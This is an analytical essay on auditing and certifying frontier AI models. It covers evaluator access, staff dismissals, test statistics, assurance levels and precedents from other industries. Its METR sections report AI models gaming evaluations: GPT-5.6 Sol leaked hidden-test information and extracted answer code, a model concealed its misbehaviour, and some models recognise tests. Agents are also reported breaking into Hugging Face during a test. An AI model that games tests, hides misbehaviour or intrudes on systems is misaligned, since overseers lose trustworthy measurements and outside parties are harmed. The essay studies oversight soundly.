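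Other terms protect the assessors. Transluce may reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, likewise calls the right to explain its limits publicly an essential part of the agreement. METR already states at the top of its reports whether redactions removed anything important, as it did for four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. These disclosures at least let readers know whether a result has been censored.

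Assessors still have less access than Sam Altman's promise suggested. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak with others, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He found OpenAI's claim that the programme fulfils the White House Accord plausible. If it does, these contracts are the best available guide to what an audit under the Accord will look like.

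A developer can also limit an evaluation by allowing little time for it, without changing the report. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release but got four, NPR reports. It narrowed its assessment to fit. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, independent work often needs at least 20. The money a developer gains by shortening a test is small compared with the billions a launch earns, but the developer would lose that money by waiting, while the harm from a shallow test would fall mostly on others.

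Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but without a deadline it could keep a bad finding private until the model has been on sale for months.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors learn much from employees, who know which tests failed and where the records are. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's review.

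KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get that access removed. All three called on OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

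Korbak added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described, that it forgives mistakes made in good faith, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that all three had broken the rules more than once. METR declined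 to comment.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. OpenAI may be right. Employees who talk to auditors can also mishandle secrets, and companies rarely publish the details of personnel cases. But OpenAI said the violations extended beyond work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that communication with such a group was part of the case.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. That didn't happen. METR was among the four organisations that OpenAI chose in November. They also feared that colleagues would become reluctant to speak, which could happen whoever is right about the dismissals. An OpenAI employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell auditors as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing rules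 on what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

### Remedies that need no statute

AI Frontiers objects to letting developers choose and pay their certifiers. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on each assessment. This would require a law, while the five remedies in the table could start without one.

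| Remedy | Pressure it removes | What it needs without a statute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The developer's choice of a lenient auditor | Agreement by all major developers to accept a neutral body's choice | Few qualified auditors; a developer can leave |
| Pooled fees | One client's control over an auditor's income | Contributions from most developers, preferably years in advance | The fund still depends on the industry |
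| Ratings of auditors | Rewards for careless work | Repeat tests, and someone to publish the scores | Too few audits to score reliably |
| Accreditation | Incompetent or fraudulent auditors | A respected standard and customers who ask for it | Developers still choose and pay |
| Guaranteed publication | Suppressed findings and secret shopping | A contract between one developer and one auditor | The auditor may lose its next contract |

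Assigning auditors has the best evidence behind it, from Gujarat, but plants there could not refuse the auditor they got. The planned Standards Authority could assign auditors to its members. Members would want to reject an auditor that works for a rival or can't protect secrets, so each might reasonably get one veto on these grounds, with published reasons. Unlimited vetoes would let developers choose their own auditors again. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic proposed a rating and assignment system for evaluators in June 2026 to stop developers from picking the most lenient one. That system was part of a proposed law, but Anthropic could offer to accept an assigned evaluator now.

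Koivula and Tlaie worked out the pooled fund in more detail. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would select, pay and rotate the assessors, and protect those who report interference. If five developers paid equal shares, one that disliked a verdict could still threaten to withdraw a fifth of the money. Paying contributions three years ahead would weaken that threat. But a fund can't secure access, and METR's experience suggests that access is at least as valuable to an evaluator as a fee.

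Ratings of auditors would be unreliable because each auditor would perform few audits. If five auditors shared 20 releases a year equally, each would perform four audits. Suppose a careless auditor makes a serious mistake in one audit out of five, and a careful one in one out of 20. The careless auditor would still have a 41 percent chance of finishing the year with a clean record. If developers remained free to choose their auditor, they could also use accurate ratings to find the most lenient one.

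Accreditation has advanced furthest. In July 2025 the British Standards Institution published BS ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. It was responding to a market in which hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance and many of them also develop AI, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*. Accreditation can exclude the worst auditors, but Gujarat's approved auditors still reported false readings.

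Someone other than the developer could also pay. In a 2014 study, Han Xia found that Standard & Poor's credit ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. Insurers or large customers could finance their own evaluator. Without the developer's help, it could test only released models, so its findings would come too late to delay a launch, but they could embarrass an auditor that had been too generous.

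Guaranteed publication is the easiest remedy to start with because Calder could adopt it alone. The contract would let the auditor announce the start of its work on Calder-4 and publish on launch day whether the model met the standard, failed it, or received too little scrutiny to judge. Calder could redact the evidence but not the verdict. The early announcement would prevent Calder from hiding a failed audit and commissioning another. Calder could also sign a five-year contract with the auditor and give up the right to cancel it. In the example with the $10 million fee, the auditor could then refuse the certificate without losing any money until the contract came up for renewal.

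## Whether tests can support a certificate before release

An auditor with a secure five-year contract could afford to refuse Calder-4 a certificate. But it would need evidence to justify either refusal or approval, and it might have only a few weeks to collect it, so even a completely honest auditor could struggle to defend its decision.

### What the auditor would have to show

The evidence needed for a certificate depends on what it certifies. It could certify that Calder-4 cannot do something dangerous, such as break into well-defended systems by itself, or that the model can do this but Calder's safeguards keep customers from using the ability.

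It is very hard to show that a model cannot do something. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capabilities if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. An auditor certifying that a model falls below this level would have to rule out both, whatever tools and instructions an attacker might supply. The auditor would also have to decide how many systems count as "many".

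Showing that a model can break into hardened systems is much easier than showing that it can't. Testers can establish the ability by watching the model break into enough of them. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have written poor instructions, allowed it too little computing power or stopped too soon.

Suppose that before testing, an auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Calder-4 has a dangerous ability, and that the tests would detect the ability 70 percent of the time if it existed. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls only to 7 percent. To get it below 1 percent, the tests would have to detect the ability at least 96 percent of the time. Nobody knows the detection rate for an ability that no earlier model had, so the auditor can't reliably say how much a clean result lowers the chance that Calder-4 is dangerous.

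An auditor can avoid this problem by assuming the worst. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It confirmed them 25 days later, after more tests. A certifier could likewise require strong safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger. This is sensible when the possible harm is severe, but it would also burden some harmless models and give their developers another reason to decline a voluntary certificate.

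Safeguards are easier to measure because testers can count how often they fail. Under the imagined standard, Calder's filters must hold 99 times in 100, so they pass a test of 100 attacks if at most one gets through. Filters that hold only 97 times in 100 still have about a 20 percent chance of passing, and filters that do hold 99 times in 100 have about a 26 percent chance of failing. An auditor that wanted 95 percent confidence in the 99 percent rate would need to run 299 attacks and see the filters block every one. Automated tools could probably run that many in a day.

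However, the calculation assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones. Real attackers keep trying until something works, then share it. The bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 became known after officials had completed their safety evaluations, which is partly why Sexton calls a finding that a model is safe "an assessment, not a scientific fact". OpenAI made a similar point about its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

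### The four AI Assurance Levels

How confident an auditor can justifiably be also depends on how much it is allowed to see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their rough cost estimates and January 2026 forecasts of when each level would become feasible.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can find | What it can still miss | Feasible |
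|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
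| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

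At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. It would typically conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

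Most outside testing before a release still reaches AAL-1 at best. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model and a "railfree" version through OpenAI's ordinary software interface, along with the model's unedited reasoning and the company's answers to a questionnaire. SecureBio had four working days with GPT-6 Astra, while an AAL-1 assessment normally takes weeks. The embedded assessments that began at OpenAI in December will last longer, but assessors may talk freely with only some employees. That is hard to reconcile with AAL-2, which calls for interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff.

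The time an audit takes is a much bigger obstacle than its fee. Even a fee of several million dollars is less than 1 percent of the roughly $0.7 billion that Anthropic might lose by delaying a release for a month. But an AAL-2 audit that began only when a model was finished could take up most of a developer's lead over its rivals.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating by a model can undermine even a well-defined measurement. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. METR detected more cheating than it had in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case the model's early submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

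METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

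Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but not under the other two. The standard could specify in advance how to score cheating, so that an auditor couldn't pick the convenient method after seeing the results. But which method to choose is unclear. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work, but breaking into the testing software is evidence of a skill relevant to how dangerous the model is.

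METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment was reasonable, but it would be a weak basis for a certificate. The scores came from the developer, and the trend is least informative about a model that jumps ahead of it, which is the kind a certifier most needs to catch.

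The results on the model's behaviour were hard to interpret too. METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had tried to conceal its misbehaviour. METR found these reports partly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. It might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. So if Calder-5 passed every behavioural test, an auditor would have to work out whether Calder had fixed the problem or hidden it. METR said that evaluators can't settle this in a traditional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

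### What evaluators think of their own tests

Many evaluators acknowledge these limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results get less accurate when testing moves from a single model to several agents working together. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass.

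Developers share some of these doubts. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026 about flaws in current safety tests. Many tests ask questions without follow-ups and count how often the model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well, although a person in distress may need a sympathetic answer and directions to help. Another model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after several follow-up questions. Models can also do well because the test questions were in their training data.

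Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations, with one AI model playing the user. This produces far more text than people can read in a few weeks, so auditors will probably depend on other AI models to grade it. According to Kumari, Anthropic warned that these AI judges can overlook harmful information and favour models from the same company. For example, they may rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful instructions follow.

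Refusals can also distort tests of ability. On two biology tests, SecureBio found that an unreleased OpenAI model outscored every other model except Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4. But those two refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions and were scored only on the ones they answered. They might have done better or worse on the rest.

Still, short tests can produce findings that a developer can act on before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the railfree version found a way around some systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though a criminal would find it inconvenient in practice. Mallen also believes there is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't cheating on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about safety, even if it is hard to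 say whether they are sufficient.

An honest auditor can often justify refusing a certificate by producing a working attack or a bypass of the filters. Granting one is defensible if the certificate makes a narrow claim, for example that specialists with full access tried for four weeks and failed to get the model to help with a listed set of attacks. Buyers may still take this to mean that the model is safe, and the developer would have little reason to correct them.

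### A 30-day review and the pace of releases

The 30-day review period in the June 2026 executive order includes about 21 working days, barely more than the 20 that evaluators say independent work often needs. It is therefore long enough for an AAL-1 evaluation but not for AAL-2. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

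A model may reach the public later than day 30, because the order's review comes before the developer shares the model with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that a wider release typically follows the partner phase. An auditor could keep working during that phase and learn from how the partners use the model, which would give the auditor more time and better evidence without further delaying the release.

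A 30-day review is long compared with the time between frontier model releases. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by 26 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. A 30-day review would have taken up more than a third of the 12 weeks between those dates.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released at least 12 models in those 12 weeks. Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder came out in the same week of October, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Giving each model a separate 30-day review would have required at least five teams working in parallel, each with specialists in hacking, biology and model behaviour. A standard could exempt smaller models and minor revisions, but deciding which revisions are minor would also take some testing.

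An auditor could start testing before training ends to avoid delaying the launch, but the developer may then change the model after the tests. SecureBio's results for GPT-5.6 Sol apply to what it calls the "representative launch candidate", and a reader has to trust that customers received a sufficiently similar model. At AAL-2, an auditor would check the similarity itself, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the answers of the tested model and the one on sale.

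### Certificates for models that keep changing

A model also keeps changing after release, as its developer adds tools and loosens filters. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the filter settings. If the developer makes a material change, the certificate drops to a lower level until the auditor has reviewed it. Deciding what counts as material is difficult, and they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. If the rule ignored any change that weakened the filters by less than half a percentage point, Calder could make ten changes of 0.2 points each and weaken its filters from 99 percent to 97 percent without triggering a review. The rule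 would therefore have to count changes cumulatively.

A rule that suspended the certificate after every change might lead Calder to delay repairing a newly discovered hole in its filters. The rule could instead allow urgent repairs immediately and have the auditor check them afterwards.

A new version can also improve in some ways and get worse in others. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. Safety may change just as unevenly, so an auditor that tests only the features the developer says it improved could miss something that got worse. Repeating all the automated tests after each update would help, and should become cheaper as auditors reuse their tools, but it would also give the developer more chances to learn what the tests contain.

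A certificate can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. When somebody discovers a new way around Calder-4's filters, the model is as dangerous as it was the day before, but the evidence behind the certificate no longer holds. A live certificate would therefore also need a public channel for reporting bypasses and a deadline for the auditor to respond.

### What a check at release can't catch

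In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them. An auditor who arrived just before a launch would have been too late to prevent the break-in. Google's and Meta's models also broke into other companies during tests.

In these cases, the testing itself was dangerous. To find out how well a model can hack, evaluators give it tools, often remove its safeguards and let it work for a long time. A certificate that required more of these tests could therefore increase the danger unless developers and auditors also isolated their test systems better. According to Kumari, Anthropic's November paper recommends restricted environments and real-time monitoring for this reason.

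A check at release may also lengthen the period of internal use. If certification delays Calder-4 for a month, Calder's engineers can keep using it in the meantime, including to build Calder-5. The delay would give the public some protection from misuse by customers but none from an accident inside the company. It could also help Calder compete with rivals that have no model as good to work with.

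OpenAI has since moved some checks earlier. For Astra and similar models, it describes a "blocking alignment evaluation" before internal use, along with stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions, and monitoring of everything the agents do, including their reasoning. "Blocking" presumably means that staff can't use the model until it passes. An outside auditor could verify that the model passed before staff used it. But the developer has to run a model to evaluate it, so even an early check leaves some risk. The check also depends on the same imperfect tests of behaviour.

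Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to assess these risks voluntarily. A certifier could require such assessments for its certificate without waiting for Congress.

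### Auditing the company, or staying inside it

Many evaluators would reply that certifying finished models is the wrong aim. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the danger. Calder's public model might be well controlled while its researchers use a more powerful version with fewer restrictions. Or its filters might be excellent, but its computers so poorly defended that a thief could copy the model and run it without them.

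A company audit can cover these cases, and the auditor can do most of the work between launches. The auditor can also check whether Calder ran the tests it promised and followed its own release rules, and no longer has to prove that a model lacks an ability.

Auditing only the procedure, however, doesn't directly show whether the model is dangerous, because Calder could perform every promised test correctly and still miss a dangerous ability. The auditor could reduce this problem by judging the tests too, but that would require evaluation science that is currently missing.

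Continuous assessment would give auditors more time and let them see decisions as they happen. The longest recent example is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. A few days of testing through a software interface could hardly have measured that change.

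But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of the company's founders described as proprietary and useful to competitors, so outsiders had to trust METR's judgment without checking it. Another laboratory can repeat a short, standardised test. The more an assessment relies on months of private conversations and confidential records, the more its value depends on the assessor's reputation and independence.

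Continuous assessment also needs a point at which the assessor must approve or reject a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. An assessor under such a scheme can warn of sudden dangers but doesn't certify that a model is safe to release.

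A voluntary scheme could combine the two by having a resident assessor issue a short verdict on each launch day and withdraw it later if conditions change. Withdrawing a certificate would be harder than refusing one, because once businesses have built Calder-4 into their products, losing the certificate would disrupt them as well as Calder, and both would put pressure on the assessor. A scheme that relies on correcting mistakes after release therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence would lead it to withdraw a certificate, and how quickly it would do so.

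## What voluntary certification achieved in other industries

A certifier that never withdraws a certificate gives its clients little reason to keep to the standard. The American chemical industry's safety programme worked in roughly this way during the 1990s. The industry's trade association could expel any company that persistently broke the programme's code, but never did. Researchers could check what the code achieved because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions.

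Voluntary certification schemes backed by insurers, large customers or a regulator have a record of results in other industries, which AI certification does not yet have. None of these schemes closely matches frontier AI, and most of the research on them measured pollution or the behaviour of websites rather than product delays.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. In polls, most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could lose public support because of a careless one. Jennifer Nash, who studied industry codes like Responsible Care, concluded that trade associations impose them only in industries that citizens and government consider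 unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

The association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, and each had to adopt the code to remain a member. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. It required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

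In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested the programme with emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, then compared every plant with others of similar size in the same line of business to see which companies were unusually dirty and whether members cleaned up faster than non-members.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. The second method is also limited, because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

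Total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could therefore have truthfully advertised large reductions, and only a comparison with non-members would have shown that the programme probably hadn't caused them. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn activists' and regulators' attention to the companies outside it.

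A larger and later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), was less favourable. It covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of company that joined. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

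The association responded to criticism. In 2002 its spokesman, Yosie, said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members also needed accredited auditors to certify their management systems, and had to renew the certificate every three years. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme "achieve its promise".

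Emissions data don't clearly show that third-party certification helped chemical companies cut pollution. In *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared the plants of companies in a voluntary program with other chemical plants, before and after the program introduced third-party certification. Emissions fell in both groups, but certification made no statistically significant difference to how fast members' emissions fell. The paper was a preliminary draft, and any effect may have been too small for it to detect.

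Still, the result is plausible because the certificate required no particular level of emissions. Auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing its environmental goals. An auditor under the White House Accord could be in the same position if a company's own standards were low.

### Why an easy certificate attracts the wrong companies

In the disclosure argument, the safest developer seeks a certificate first and the others follow. This assumes that the certificate proves how safe a model is. If it proves very little, the order can reverse through what economists call adverse selection, because a company with something to hide gains more from looking respectable than a company that customers already trust does.

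Suppose any AI developer can buy a safety seal for 5 by describing its own practices. Customers already trust one developer, Ashby, so the seal would add only 2 to its sales. They have doubts about another, Brandt, and the seal would add 12 to its sales. Only Brandt buys one. Now suppose the certifier also inspects the model, and Brandt would have to spend 10 on repairs to pass. The seal would then cost Brandt 15, so Brandt stops buying it. Once customers notice that only safe models have the seal, it may become worth more than 5 to Ashby.

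Responsible Care is a weak example of worse-performing companies choosing to join a voluntary program. Its members were dirtier than average, but many didn't choose the code separately, because companies already in the association had to adopt it or leave. King and Lenox also found no sign that unusually dirty companies rushed to join in later years. Online privacy seals are a better example, because each website decided whether to apply.

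### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of privacy seals in the early years of online shopping. To display the seal, a website paid up to $7,999 a year, described its own privacy practices, and agreed to let TRUSTe handle complaints. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and that it had not concluded that any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a website to change anything.

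Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software automatically visited websites, gave each one a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and looked for spyware. The comparison covered roughly half a million popular sites. Of those with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4 percent failed these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of those without it.

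A seal should make a customer trust a site more only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. Edelman found the seal on 874 of about 516,000 trustworthy sites (0.17 percent) and 50 of about 13,200 untrustworthy sites (0.38 percent). A customer who understood these numbers would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe's members may have done worse because they ran complicated sites, which can fail in more ways than a simple page of text. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address. Certified sites still did worse, though by a smaller margin.

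TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified site had to change something before receiving it. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because he measured what customers could infer from the seal, not whether it improved the sites that applied. A bad site that improves slightly can remain worse than average. A fairer criticism is that SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't prohibit. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that customers took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

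Businesses kept paying for TRUSTe's seal even though it meant little, which Edelman attributes to customers learning slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and none of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests. By January 2006 it had certified 1,554 sites, of which 3.4 percent failed. The early members had given the seal a good reputation, which worse companies could then use. The same could happen to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would also start with well-known founders, if it later admitted weaker developers on easy terms.

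BBBOnLine, a competing seal programme, examined applicants more closely and required them to have a satisfactory complaints record. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample failed the tests, about 1 percent. With so few failures, the difference from uncertified sites wasn't statistically significant, though the result is often used to argue for strict certification. The programme also stayed small, issuing only 631 certificates. It had a backlog of applications and later closed to new applicants.

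The government had little incentive to intervene, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had endorsed privacy seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive privacy rules. The FTC took action against TRUSTe in 2014, saying it had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay only $200,000.

### ISO 14001 and environmental compliance

ISO 14001 has a better record, although it doesn't require a factory to pollute less either. The International Organization for Standardization introduced it in 1996. A factory that wants a certificate must review its environmental practices, make somebody responsible for each problem and plan how to correct it. Companies may declare their own compliance, but the organization strongly encourages outside audits. Setting this up and having it audited cost from roughly $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory,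 and auditors returned every year.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators considered each facility in violation. To separate the effect of certification from differences among the facilities, they estimated how likely each one was to get certified, based on its past violations, emissions, size and inspections, and accounted for that estimate when comparing compliance.

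The facilities most likely to join had middling compliance records. Those that always obeyed the law had little to gain, and those that always broke it may have found the changes too expensive. This pattern differs from simple adverse selection, and the cost of certification may help explain why. A company that wanted to look better without changing anything would still have to pay $100,000 for the system and admit an auditor to the factory every year.

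Potoski and Prakash concluded that certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about 25 days a year. Without the statistical corrections, the difference was about four days a year, with certified facilities in violation 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 percent. Most of the estimated benefit therefore depends on whether the model correctly predicted how the certified facilities would have behaved without certification. The result held under several other statistical methods, but a randomized experiment like the one in Gujarat would have been more convincing.

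A second study, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. But in their review, Vidovic and colleagues cite one study that found a weak negative effect on emissions improvement and another that found benefits mainly for early adopters.

Potoski and Prakash suspected that outside audits explained why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. If audits were enough, Responsible Care should have improved after the chemical association copied its certification from ISO 14001 in 2005. The results may differ because one study measured legal compliance and the other measured emissions. Chemical plants may also have had less room to improve, because by 2002 laws already covered three quarters of the activities in the original Responsible Care programme, up from 13 percent in 1988.

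Factories also faced outside pressure to get certified. Ford required it of its suppliers, and factories that the government inspected more often were more likely to apply. Potoski and Prakash didn't claim that certification could replace regulation, or that it would still work if the law were weaker. ISO 14001 is therefore limited evidence about AI, because it helped factories obey detailed rules that inspectors already enforced, while a frontier developer has few legal limits on what it may release.

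### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere would lead the government to close all their plants. The main history of INPO, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

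Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade the plant. The grades aren't public, but the companies' chief executives see them at a meeting each year, where an executive whose plant is among the worst faces peers whose businesses that plant puts at risk.

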